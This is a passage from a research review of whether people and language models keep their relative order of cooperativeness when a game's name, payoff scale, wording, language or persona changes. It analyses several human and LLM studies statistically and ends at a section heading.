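In the first experiment, Liberman and colleagues asked resident assistants in Stanford dormitories, who knew the students personally, to predict who would cooperate and who would defect. Forty-eight undergraduate men then played seven rounds of a game. Half were told it was called the Wall Street Game, and half were told it was called the Community Game. According to Matthew O'Brien's 2013 account in *The Atlantic*, 67% cooperated in the Community Game and 33% in the Wall Street Game. The resident assistants' predictions did not distinguish the students who cooperated from those who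 defected.

The second experiment repeated the design in Hebrew with Israeli Air Force trainees, whose instructors made the predictions. The trainees played five rounds of either the Bursa Game, after the word for a stock exchange, or the Kommuna Game. In both experiments, Liberman and colleagues found that the friendlier name raised first-round cooperation by about 30 to 40 percentage points or more. Cooperation fell in later rounds as players responded to one another's defections, but it stayed higher under the friendlier name. The predictors expected the name to matter, but their forecasts for the two names differed by only 15 to 20 points, even when the researchers made the contrast between the names plain.

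Other researchers have found similar effects. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* lists several studies in which people cooperated more in a "community game" than in a "Wall Street" or "stock market" game, and a 1974 experiment in which "international negotiations" drew more cooperation than "economic bargaining".

Part of the effect probably comes from what players expect of each other. Liberman and colleagues found that players' expectations about their partner influenced their own moves. In a game of several rounds, even a selfish player can benefit from cooperating with a partner they expect to cooperate, because the partner may continue if the player reciprocates. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020) found framing effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other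 has no say. This fits the explanation, since a dictator has no partner's move to predict.

The Stanford result falls short of proving that only the situation matters, though it is often presented as proof. A study of 48 people will miss a true correlation of 0.2 about seven times in ten, and 0.2 is typical for correlations between single acts. Each player's first move was also a single yes-or-no choice, the kind of measure that Epstein considered too noisy to reveal a trait. The resident assistants may have judged the students' general helpfulness correctly and still had little chance of predicting that one choice.

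The experiment also did not test rank-order stability, because each student played under only one of the two names. It found a very large framing effect. Testing rank-order stability would have required the same students to play both games, to see whether those who cooperated most in the Wall Street Game also cooperated most in the Community Game.

Even that test would have been hard to interpret from single choices. Suppose one-third of people cooperate in the Wall Street Game and two-thirds in the Community Game, and everyone who cooperates in the first also cooperates in the second. Nobody moves against the trend, so the order of people from least to most cooperative is as stable as it can be. The correlation between the two choices is still only 0.5, because a third of the people switch from defecting to cooperating. When a framing changes the average a lot, the correlation between single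 choices can be modest even if the order is very stable.

### The same people in different games

More is known about whether people who cooperate more than others in one game also do so in another. Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand (2014) tested this with Americans they recruited online. In their main comparison, 576 people each made four decisions that could benefit someone else at a cost to themselves. They divided money in a dictator game, gave to a common pot in a public goods game, and played both roles in a trust game, where a first player sends money that the experimenter multiplies and a second player chooses how much to return.

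Participants who gave more in one game tended to give more in the others. A factor analysis, a method for finding common sources behind a set of correlations, grouped the four decisions together and put decisions to punish others in a separate group. Peysakhovich and colleagues concluded that people have a general and lasting inclination to give up something of their own to benefit others, and called it the "cooperative phenotype". They added that the games are not interchangeable, because decisions in some also depend on what a player expects of others or on a preference for equal shares.

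Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, looked for the same pattern in more than 7,000 people from Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. The correlations were nearly all positive but small:

| Games compared | Country | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator and public goods | United States | 582 | 0.31 |
| Dictator and public goods | Norway | 605 | 0.22 |
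| Dictator and public goods | Austria | 320 | 0.13 |
| Dictator and public goods | Sweden | 199 | 0.12 |
| Public goods and Prisoner's Dilemma | Norway | 456 | 0.13 |
| Dictator and Prisoner's Dilemma | Norway | 915 | 0.05 |

If the scores were bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that whichever of two Norwegians was more generous in one game was also more generous in the other about 57% of the time (calculated here). The two figures for the Prisoner's Dilemma may understate how consistent the Norwegians were, because they played it about four months after the other two games and it gave them only one yes-or-no choice.

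Extreme behaviour was more stable over time. Reigstad and colleagues sorted the Norwegians into those who gave nothing in both early games, those who gave everything in both, and those in between. Four months later, cooperation rates were about 30% in the first group, 50% in the middle group and 60% in the most generous group. In Peysakhovich and colleagues' American data, the first group's rate was 21%, and the other two were close to the Norwegian figures. The three groups kept the same average order in both countries, even though most individual comparisons between games were little better than guesses.

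Reigstad and colleagues also gave each person a stability score, which is 1 minus the distance between the person's average choices at the two times, on a scale from 0 to 1. About 71% of people scored above 0.67, which the researchers count as high stability. But about 55% would have passed the same mark if everyone had picked a number between 0 and 1 at random both times, so the 71% is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. The score measures whether people repeat their own level of giving, which is closer to within-model invariance than to a stable order.

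Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They had the same people play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a public goods game and a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. They then tested a well-known theory that people dislike unequal outcomes to different degrees. The theory predicted the group's overall behaviour in each game reasonably well, but it was worse at predicting which individuals would behave that way. The motives it seemed to capture in one game correlated only weakly with those it seemed to capture in the same person in other games.

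The gap between those two results shows why it is a mistake to assume that individuals are consistent because group results are similar. Blanco and colleagues point out that most earlier tests compared different samples of people in different games. Suppose that 30% of players are selfish in each of two games. A theory that assumes a fixed 30% of selfish people will fit both games perfectly, even if the selfish players in the first game are all generous in the second. Someone could make the same mistake with models by seeing a similar spread of cooperation rates in two framings and assuming that the same models are at the top.

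*Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* (2023) comes somewhat closer to following the same people across framings. Its subjects made decisions in ten situations that involved generosity, trust and fairness, among other things, both anonymously and with a photograph of the partner. In the anonymous condition, individuals were consistent within and across the ten situations. The photographs changed behaviour, and subjects cooperated more with partners whose faces a separate panel had judged generous or trustworthy. Like a new story, a photograph leaves the payoffs unchanged, but it also gives the player information about the partner, so it is not a pure change of framing.

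A cleaner test is hard to run on people. Someone who has just played the Wall Street Game may notice that the Community Game has the same payoffs, or may repeat their first choice to seem consistent. Waiting several months between games reduces this problem but gives the person time to change.

### What carries over to language models

This obstacle doesn't arise with models, because a researcher can present both names to the same model in separate conversations, in either order, and the model keeps no memory of one conversation in the next. The researcher can also repeat each test hundreds of times to measure a cooperation rate, whereas a person in a one-shot game makes only one choice.

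Models should be held to a higher standard than people, because much of the weakness in the human correlations comes from noise in single choices, and rerunning a model removes most of that noise. A correlation of 0.3 between two framings would be a worse result for models whose rates were measured precisely than for people who each chose once. But rerunning the same framing is like Mischel and Peake's repeated observations of one behaviour, and only more framings can show whether the models' ranking holds elsewhere. Stability over four months also means little if the developer has not changed the model.

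Detecting a correlation of 0.2 four times out of five takes nearly 200 independent subjects. Reigstad and colleagues had far more than that, while most studies of language models test fewer than twenty models, many of which share training data and methods. If models had a cooperative phenotype as weak as the human one, current studies would usually miss it, because they can detect only a much more stable ranking than the one found in people.

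With so few subjects, one unusual model can also dominate the result. Suppose the top model of ten falls to the bottom when the framing changes, while the other nine keep their relative order. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is then only 0.45. A researcher with 600 human subjects can ignore one such case, but one with ten models should print the full ranking in each framing alongside the correlation.

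Models' training data may also include descriptions of the experiments. The Wall Street Game is a popular example in psychology teaching, so a model that defects when the prompt uses that name may be reproducing a familiar result. Less famous names and newly written stories reduce this risk.

People who cooperate more in games may not cooperate more elsewhere. In Peysakhovich and colleagues' games, the people who cooperated most endorsed cooperative values more strongly but did not report more cooperative behaviour in their past. The games all involved free money, anonymous partners and no later contact, so this shared setting may partly explain why people behaved consistently across them. Tests of models also share a setting, usually a short prompt with a payoff rule and two options. A ranking of models by how cooperative they are could hold across every change of story in that format and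 still not hold when the models spend hours negotiating a real contract.

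## Whether the order survives changes of label, wording, language and stakes

Researchers can change how a game looks by multiplying its payoffs, rewording its rules, translating it or telling it as a different story. The size of the change does not reliably predict whether models keep their order. In one experiment, changing only the numbers moved a model from last place to first. In another, two models kept their order even when the game was completely retold.

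### Changing only the numbers

Multiplying every payoff by the same constant changes the numbers in a prompt but not its wording or the incentives. Han and colleagues did this with their police-interrogation version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which five models played for ten rounds against copies of themselves. They used ten scales, with penalties ranging from 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1 at the smallest to 0, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 at the largest. The table gives cooperation rates at seven of the scales, with each model's rank in brackets. Each rate comes from 200 games, spread evenly over five languages and over agents told to be cooperative or selfish.

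| Model | ×0.01 | ×0.1 | ×0.25 | ×1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% (1) | 69% (1) | 87% (1) | 77% (2) | 75% (2) | 73% (1) | 68% (2) |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% (5) | 44% (4) | 82% (2) | 81% (1) | 88% (1) | 65% (3) | 87% (1) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% (3) | 54% (2) | 64% (3) | 58% (3) | 63% (3) | 66% (2) | 65% (3) |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% (2) | 49% (3) | 46% (4) | 42% (5) | 42% (5) | 40% (5) | 41% (4) |
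| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% (4) | 38% (5) | 37% (5) | 45% (4) | 44% (4) | 41% (4) | 40% (5) |

Across all ten scales, Kendall's W is 0.65, compared with about 0.10 for unrelated rankings, and the average Spearman correlation between two scales is 0.61 (both calculated here). The correlation averages 0.85 among the eight scales from 0.25 upwards, but only 0.18 between those eight and the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeds 1.

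Grok accounts for most of the changes in the order, and without it the average correlation over all ten scales rises from 0.61 to 0.83. Grok's cooperation fell and rose as the penalties grew, a pattern that no sensible view of the stakes would produce. It cooperated 82% of the time at a quarter of the original penalties, 63% at half and 81% at the original level, and its cooperation dipped again at 100 times the original.

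Four of the ten model pairs kept their order at every scale. Gemini always cooperated more than GPT, Qwen and Claude, and GPT always cooperated more than Claude. Grok is in four of the six pairs that changed order. Its crossover with Claude is well beyond chance, because their 95% intervals are clearly separate at both the smallest scale and a quarter of the original penalties. The crossover between Qwen and Claude is doubtful, because although Qwen was clearly ahead at two of the small scales, Claude never led by more than 4 points and the intervals overlapped whenever it did lead.

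Two models with very different average cooperation rates can still rank in the opposite order under some conditions. Averaged over all scales and languages, Gemini's rate was 34 points higher than Claude's, and Grok's was 30 points higher. By this report's count, Gemini was ahead of Claude in all fifty combinations of language and scale, but Grok was behind Claude in nine because its rate varied so much.

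A buyer who tested the models only at the original penalties would have picked Grok, which cooperated 81% of the time in that test but only 27% at the smallest scale. Gemini was a close second at the original penalties and cooperated at least 68% of the time at every scale.

In Han and colleagues' analysis of variance, lasting differences between models account for 45% of the variance in cooperation rates, differences in how models react to scale for 18%, and differences in how they react to language for 17%. These figures imply that a test in one language at one scale ranks models much less reliably than an average over all fifty combinations. The relative coefficient is about 0.44 for the single test and about 0.87 for the average (calculated here). These estimates are rough because they rest on five models. Testing one model in all fifty combinations cost between about $4 and $67 at list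 prices, which most buyers could afford.

On the opening move, before either player had anything to react to, Grok's cooperation rate already varied by 76 points across the scales, and Gemini's by 37. So the main cause isn't retaliation, which can magnify a small difference in a repeated game because one early defection may provoke many more. Han and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Numbers below 1 are rarer in such games, and models break them into different pieces of text. The crime story and the instruction to be cooperative or selfish may also carry more weight at small stakes, because they stay the same while the penalties shrink. The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right.

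Han and colleagues conclude that cooperation measures should not be treated as fixed traits of a model. They are right about cooperation rates, but their data support this conclusion less strongly for the models' ranking. The ranking was fairly stable across the eight larger scales, and Gemini stayed ahead of Claude and Qwen throughout.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* tests stakes more roughly, by giving players in a public goods game 10, 20 or 40 tokens at the start of each round. Llama 3.3 contributed 95%, 94% and 86% of its tokens, and o1-mini 50%, 27% and 15%. The order held, and the gap grew from 45 to 71 percentage points. Players also had a separate allowance for rewarding and punishing one another, which did not grow with the starting sum, so the test did not scale the whole game. The results for 10 and 40 tokens also come from one run each.

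### Changing the layout of a prompt

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with an instruction to be strategic and maximise their own payoff. They kept the payoffs the same but presented the instruction as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran every condition 30 times.

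When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bulleted list than with the paragraph. The gap between the two formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

Given those gaps, GPT-5.2 must have cooperated at least 76% of the time with the paragraph and at most 24% with the list. If DeepSeek's nearly constant rate was between those two figures, DeepSeek cooperated less than GPT-5.2 with the paragraph and more with the list. The order could have stayed the same only if DeepSeek almost always cooperated or almost always defected. In that case, its steadiness might be a floor or ceiling effect, since a model that always defects shows no reaction to layout.

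Ye and colleagues also varied how they showed GPT-5.2 the history of earlier rounds, which usually shifted cooperation by less than 10 points. A researcher who had tested only that change would have judged the model's behaviour stable.

### Rewording the rules

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) measured bluffing rather than cooperation, but the same question about order applies. In its game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and announces a number at least as high. Each player also chooses the lowest announcement they will challenge from their opponent. The player with the higher announcement earns 3 points. A player caught bluffing loses 4 points, and a player who challenges an honest opponent loses 2. The bluff rate is how often players who receive 3 or lower announce a number higher than the one they received.

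The researchers described the game in three ways: in ordinary game language, as a formal mechanism, and as a bare list of payoffs. Two models each played ten games against themselves under each description.

| Model | Original wording | Formal wording | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.8% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9% | 67.4% | 65.0% |

Under the original wording, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate was 51 percentage points lower than Claude's, a difference of about nine standard errors. Under the other two wordings, its rate was 8.5 and 7.3 points higher than Claude's, but these differences are only 1.2 and 1.1 standard errors (calculated here). Pooling those two wordings gives a difference of about 8 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 18. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because this calculation treats moves within one game as independent.

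So GPT-4o-mini's large lead in honesty disappeared, but the data do not establish that the order reversed. If GPT-4o-mini really bluffs 8 points more often under one of the new wordings, a study would need about 60 games per model under that wording, rather than ten, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The three descriptions also differ in more than style. Only the original uses the word "bluff", with a worked example. Each round, the other two restate the permitted range of announcements, which starts at the player's own number, and this draws attention to the room for exaggeration. GPT-4o-mini may have reacted to the word or to the displayed range, and the experiment doesn't show which.

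In the main experiment, which used the original wording, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest bluffing rate of the models with usable data, at 11%. The highest rate was 73%. Someone choosing an honest agent from that ranking would have picked GPT-4o-mini, but its rates under the other wordings, 65% and 67%, would have placed it near the dishonest end.

Because of a software error, the first version of this paper wrongly reported that both models stopped bluffing entirely under the two new wordings. The program had failed to save part of the record for those wordings, and the analysis counted the missing data as zeros. Both models therefore appeared to tie for last place in a game where they bluffed more than half the time.

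A related error made Kimi K2 look like a ruthless strategist. The model reasons at length before answering, and it often used up its limit of 1,024 tokens without producing an answer. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 78% of its responses were empty, and the program recorded each as a defection. Han and colleagues also count an answer as a defection if their program can't read it after three attempts, although they set a limit of 2% on such cases. If a model gives unreadable answers more often in one framing than in another, this kind of rule can change its rank even if its choices stay the same.

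### A vote with two descriptions

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine that every living human must vote for A or B. In one wording, anyone who picks A will survive, and anyone who picks B will die if fewer than half of the voters pick B. In the other, if most people pick A, those who picked B will die, and if most people pick B, everyone will survive. The outcomes are the same except in an exact tie, which the second wording doesn't cover.

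Every model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first wording and 68.8% of answers to the second.

Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice, but the payoffs only weakly support this. Everyone also survives if everyone picks A, so a good collective outcome does not require B. A vote for B helps only other people who picked B, by making them more likely to reach half. The second wording also never says outright that picking A is safe, so some of the shift towards B may come from models missing that fact rather than from greater concern for others.

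| Family | Models | Chose B, first wording | Chose B, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT | 18 | 8.9% | 71.1% |
| Qwen | 15 | 4.7% | 70.7% |
| GLM | 8 | 4.4% | 46.3% |
| Grok | 3 | 3.3% | 68.3% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71.4% |
| Doubao | 4 | 0% | 83.8% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 37.5% |
| Kimi | 3 | 0% | 80.0% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85.0% |
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% |

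DeepSeek chose B most often under the first wording and least often under the second. Mistral went from never choosing B to always choosing it. The Spearman correlation between the two columns is −0.63 (calculated here), so families that chose B more often under one wording tended to choose it less often under the other.

That figure is fragile evidence of a reversed order. Six of the eleven families are tied at zero under the first wording, a floor effect, so the first column gives no order among them. Leaving out DeepSeek alone weakens the correlation to −0.49.

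The differences above zero also rest on few answers, since only 70 of the 1,640 answers to the first wording were B. Wang and Zhang set the models to give nearly the same answer each time, so 20 answers from one model are far from 20 independent observations. A single unusual model could have produced all 15 of DeepSeek's B answers, or all 14 of Qwen's. The published rates combine all the models in a family, so they can't show whether individual models kept their order.

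Refusals also affect the table. Claude models declined to give a clear answer in 70 cases under the first wording and 80 under the second. In every other case they chose A under the first wording and B under the second, so their 71.4% reflects a complete switch among clear answers. Counting only answers of A or B moves several families up or down, but the correlation remains −0.63.

The order did hold in one comparison by Wang and Zhang, where models that showed their reasoning were less willing to take the risk under both wordings. Answers with visible reasoning chose B 0.3% of the time under the first wording and 25.4% under the second, compared with 5.4% and 81.1% for answers without it. The comparison is exploratory, since the two groups contain different models, which may differ in other ways.

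DeepSeek fell from first to last because the models around it changed more, as GPT-3.5 did in the older comparison of a business meeting with a conversation between friends. Claude Haiku stayed steady in the bluffing game while GPT-4o-mini overtook it, at least nominally. A model that behaves almost identically in every framing can therefore have a very unstable rank. When the stakes changed, Grok instead moved past models that were mostly steadier than it was.

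### Translating the game

Translation replaces every word of the prompt but is meant to keep its content. Han and colleagues ran their experiment in five languages. The table shows each model's cooperation rate in each language, averaged over the ten payoff scales (calculated here from their results).

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71% (3) | 73% (2) | 76% (2) | 71% (1) | 84% (1) |
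| Grok 4.20 | 74% (2) | 80% (1) | 84% (1) | 60% (2) | 59% (2) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% (1) | 66% (3) | 57% (3) | 55% (4) | 46% (3) |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% (4) | 37% (5) | 47% (4) | 46% (5) | 42% (4) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% (5) | 43% (4) | 24% (5) | 57% (3) | 42% (5) |

The order is moderately stable. W is 0.74, compared with about 0.20 for unrelated rankings, and the average Spearman correlation is 0.67. Gemini and Grok ranked above Claude and Qwen in all five languages, so a buyer testing in any one language could have told those two pairs apart.

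GPT was the least predictable. It cooperated most in English, at 80%, but only 46% of the time in Arabic. The English and Chinese rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10, because GPT fell from first to fourth and Claude rose from last to third. A company deploying a model in China would therefore learn little from English tests about how the models rank there.

The Chinese and Arabic prompts have a flaw: they list penalties but ask for the highest reward. This may explain some of the differences in how the models rank across languages, but not most of them, because the average correlation among English, French and Vietnamese alone is 0.73, only slightly higher than for all five languages.

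A model's sensitivity to one kind of framing is a poor guide to its sensitivity to another. Claude's average cooperation rate varied by only 8 points across payoff scales but by 34 across languages, while Grok's varied by 64 points across scales and 25 across languages. Qwen's average was steady across both, though that average combines very different behaviour under the cooperative and selfish instructions.

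### Adding morality or a community

Ye and colleagues also kept the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs fixed while describing the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms. The moral version generally produced more cooperation than the other two. When two models played each other, it produced higher average earnings.

That is a change in the average, which doesn't show whether the models kept their order. These models differed greatly in how they reacted to layout, so it is plausible that some changed places here too.

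*Corrupted by Reasoning* provides the clearest case of models keeping their order when the story changed. In its public goods game, seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds. In each round, each copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. The technical version called these the Sanctioning Institution and the Sanction-Free Institution. The community version called them the Accountable Group and the Independent Group, and described contributions as investments by community members.

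In the community version, Llama 3.3 still gave about 94% of its tokens, while 46% of o1-mini's choices counted as free riding (contributing 5 tokens or fewer out of 20). Even if o1-mini gave 5 tokens in each of those choices and all 20 in the rest, it averaged at most about 13 tokens, or 66% (calculated here). Llama's lead was therefore at least 28 points.

The result is still weak evidence about models in general. The researchers ran the community version only once per model. Each run produced 105 contribution decisions, but these are not independent, because players could see what others had done in earlier rounds. The researchers also picked Llama and o1-mini because they were opposite types in the main experiment, one increasingly cooperative and the other increasingly selfish, so their order was unlikely to reverse.

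The experiment with the community story would have been a harder test if it had compared models with similar results. In the main experiment, GPT-4o contributed 13.7 tokens on average, DeepSeek-V3 14.3 and GPT-4o-mini 14.9, so a change of story that moved one of them by 2 tokens more than another could reverse their order. The community story experiment included none of these three.

### Rankings of ability are unstable too

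Rewording also changes how models rank on tests of language and reasoning. The average correlations for cooperation, 0.61 across payoff scales and 0.67 across languages, fall within the range that Mizrahi and colleagues found when they reworded such tests. The studies used models and changes too different for a closer comparison, but they give no reason to think that cooperation rankings are always less stable than skill rankings.

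Formatting also has large effects on skill. Pechon-Elkins and Chun cite a 2024 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which changes to spacing, separators and capital letters moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 points, the same amount that layout moved GPT-5.2's cooperation. A model's reaction to a reformatted game may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to prompts rather than its attitude to other players.

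An average over wordings is easier to interpret on an ability test, because the test has correct answers. If a model solves a problem under one wording and fails under another, the failure is an error. The bluffing game has no correct bluff rate, so the average depends on which wordings a researcher includes. Across all three wordings, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 47% of the time and Claude Haiku 58%, which makes GPT-4o-mini look more honest. Without the original wording, the averages are 66% and 58%, and Claude Haiku looks more honest.

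## Whether the order survives personas and changes of task

Relabelling, rewording or translating a game still leaves the model free to decide how much to cooperate. A persona such as "You are selfish" is an instruction to behave in a particular way, so a model that cooperates less after reading it is following that instruction. A change of task is closer to an ordinary reframing. Requesting a news article instead of a school essay changes what the model has to produce without instructing it to write kinder or angrier prose.

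A model's rank under a persona reflects both its own tendency to cooperate and how closely it follows the persona. If every model followed its persona perfectly, all of them would always cooperate under a cooperative persona and never under a selfish one, so there would be no order to measure. A model that ignores instructions may be the most cooperative under a selfish persona and the least cooperative under a cooperative one. If the order holds across opposite personas, the models' own tendencies must therefore differ by more than their obedience does. When only the task changes, there is no persona to follow, so a preserved order would mean that the difference between two models shows up in different kinds of work.

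Personas matter a great deal to buyers, because a company that deploys a negotiating agent will usually tell it whose interests to serve.

### Kindness under five personas

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) ranks models on qualities such as kindness, where people may disagree about which answer is best. Two models answer the same question, usually one from the internet forum r/AskReddit, and a third model judges which answer better fits a list of criteria. The answering models never see the criteria, and the judge doesn't know who wrote which answer. One of the eight criteria for kindness is whether an answer promotes cooperation, so the kindness score has some bearing on cooperation, but it measures what models write, not what they choose in a game.

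Judges that score well themselves have more influence on the result. If T(i,j) is the weight that judge i gives to the answers of model j, the scores t add up to 1 and satisfy

t(j) = Σᵢ t(i) × T(i,j)

Chang and colleagues gave five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3) five personas each: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. They scored the 25 combinations for kindness and split the variance of the scores into two parts:

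total variance = variance of the models' averages + average variance within each model

Differences between the models' averages accounted for 21% of the variance, and variation within models accounted for the other 79%. Chang and colleagues attribute the 79% to the personas and take the 21% as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

But the 79% is all the variation left after accounting for the model averages, so it combines the persona effect, the interaction between model and persona, and noise. Only the interaction and noise can reorder the models, and the published split doesn't show how large they are, so it is consistent with either a stable or an unstable order. The split also depends on which averages are accounted for first, and starting with the persona averages would have counted the interaction as part of the models' share.

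The 21% is also close to what chance would produce. If the 25 scores were random, with no lasting differences between models, the five models' mean scores would still account for about 17% of the variance on average, and for 21% or more nearly three times in ten (calculated here). The 21% would be stronger evidence if most of the remaining 79% were a true persona effect, because less of the variance would then be due to chance. As it stands, the split is compatible with a stable order but is not evidence of one.

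In another test in the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B was rated the least loving of four small models. It scored 1426, and the highest scored 1468. When its prompt included a list of loving principles, its score rose to 1579. Only Llama was given the principles, so the test doesn't show how the four would rank if they all had them. But it suggests that a buyer choosing among these models could gain more from writing a good prompt than from picking the right model.

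### Cooperative and selfish instructions in games

The payoff-scaling experiment by Han and colleagues lets us separate the persona effect from the interaction. Half of the agents had a cooperative instruction and half a selfish one, and no agent saw its partner's instruction. For each model, the paper gives the difference in cooperation between the two instructions, averaged over the two smallest payoff scales and over the eight larger ones. The rate under each instruction is the model's average rate plus or minus half of that difference. The table shows these rates, which were calculated for this report and are accurate to about a point, with ranks in brackets.

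| Model | "Cooperative", larger stakes | "Selfish", larger stakes | "Cooperative", smallest stakes | "Selfish", smallest stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 86% (1) | 64% (3) | 51% (1) | 97% (1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 65% (2.5) | 96% (1) | 13% (4) | 58% (3) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 65% (2.5) | 63% (4) | 42% (2) | 56% (4) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% (4) | 32% (5) | 28% (3) | 51% (5) |
| Qwen3 235B | 8% (5) | 76% (2) | 3% (5) | 94% (2) |

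In this game, the models' order did not hold when the instruction changed. The Spearman correlation between the "cooperative" and "selfish" rankings is 0.05 at the larger stakes and 0.10 at the smallest. When only the stakes change, the correlation is 0.82 for "cooperative" and 0.60 for "selfish", so changing the persona altered the ranking far more than changing the stakes did.

The order reversed most clearly between Claude and Qwen. At the larger stakes, Claude cooperated 44 points more than Qwen under the cooperative instruction and 45 points less under the selfish one. The 95% intervals on the persona effects are only a few points wide, so chance can't explain the reversal. Averaged over the two instructions, both models cooperated 42% of the time, so reporting only the average would make them look identical.

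Much of the inconsistency comes from Qwen. Without it, the correlation at the larger stakes rises from 0.05 to 0.63. Some comparisons held in all four columns. For example, Gemini cooperated at least 20 points more than Claude in each, so a buyer choosing between them would have made the same choice under either instruction.

These rates also show how a variance split like the one in EigenBench can mislead. At the larger stakes, differences between the models' averages account for about 45% of the variance, and the other 55% is within models. Only 5 of those 55 points come from the persona effect, and the other 50 come from the interaction (calculated here). Treating the whole 55% as a persona effect would wrongly suggest that the models keep their order across personas.

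Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every scale, possibly because a "cooperative" suspect in the police story could be one who helps the police. All five models did so at the two smallest scales, but Claude and Gemini did the opposite when the stakes were larger. The ambiguity alone can't explain that switch, because the story was the same at every scale. The experiment also didn't test the models without a persona, so it can't show which ranking, if either, matches their uninstructed behaviour.

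A public goods game avoids the problem with the police. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had GPT-4o play against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and each player received 10 points per round. The prompt told each model to prioritise collective welfare or to maximise its own payoff, or it gave only the rules. It also described the opponent either as another AI agent or, falsely, as the model itself.

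The table shows how much more or less each model contributed per round when it believed it was playing itself. Both players had the same instruction in every case.

| Model | Collective | Neutral | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

Naming the opponent lowered contributions under the collective instruction and raised them under the selfish one. For each model, it reduced the collective instruction's advantage by 3.1 to 5.5 points out of 10 (calculated here). The effect of a persona can therefore depend heavily on an apparently minor detail elsewhere in the prompt.

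When the opponent was named, GPT-4o's contribution fell 1.8 points more than Claude's under the collective instruction, so the two changed places only if GPT-4o had been ahead by less than that. Under the neutral and selfish instructions, their contributions changed by nearly the same amount. Because these figures are changes in contributions rather than the contributions themselves, they don't show whether the model that gave more under the collective instruction also gave more under the selfish one. The models also played each other and often matched each other's contributions, which makes any difference between them harder to see.

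Even the effect of naming depended on the prompt. In a second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, no longer asked for reasoning before each move, and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's identity every round. For two selfish players, the increase from naming shrank from 3.0 to 0.1 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.5 for Claude. For Llama and Qwen, it became a small decrease.

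### Whether a persona keeps its effect

Comparing models under a persona assumes that the persona has a fairly steady effect within each model. Kovač and colleagues tested this in 21 older models, the newest from January 2024. They ranked the characters each model played rather than ranking the models against each other.

Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction or 50 real people. In character, it chatted with a copy of itself about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, then answered a questionnaire about ten personal values. If the personas worked reliably, a character that was more benevolent than another after the chat about chess would also be more benevolent after the one about a joke.

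The order of the characters was not very stable. In the best model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, the average correlation between topics was 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. Two studies of human values found higher correlations, 0.57 from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 from age 20 to 28, even though they spanned years rather than a short chat.

The characters also drifted towards similar values as conversations grew longer. In Mixtral, this lowered the correlation for fictional characters from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.15 after 43. When the characters had to decide how many of their ten coins to give to a beggar, the highest correlation in any model was only 0.31.

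These findings suggest a problem for comparisons between models, though they don't show whether Mixtral is more benevolent than Llama. Most game experiments use short prompts and stop after a few rounds. If personas still fade in current models, and fade faster in some than in others, a ranking measured right after the persona instruction might not hold forty messages into a negotiation.

A persona can also have less effect in one task than in another. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave agents the same personality prompts in small talk, a refund dispute, a group decision and a conversation with someone in distress. In a language model's ratings of the dialogues, high and low levels of a trait differed more clearly in the small talk and the group decision than in the refund dispute. A persona tested in casual conversation may therefore have a weaker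 effect in a negotiation.

### Changing the task without a persona

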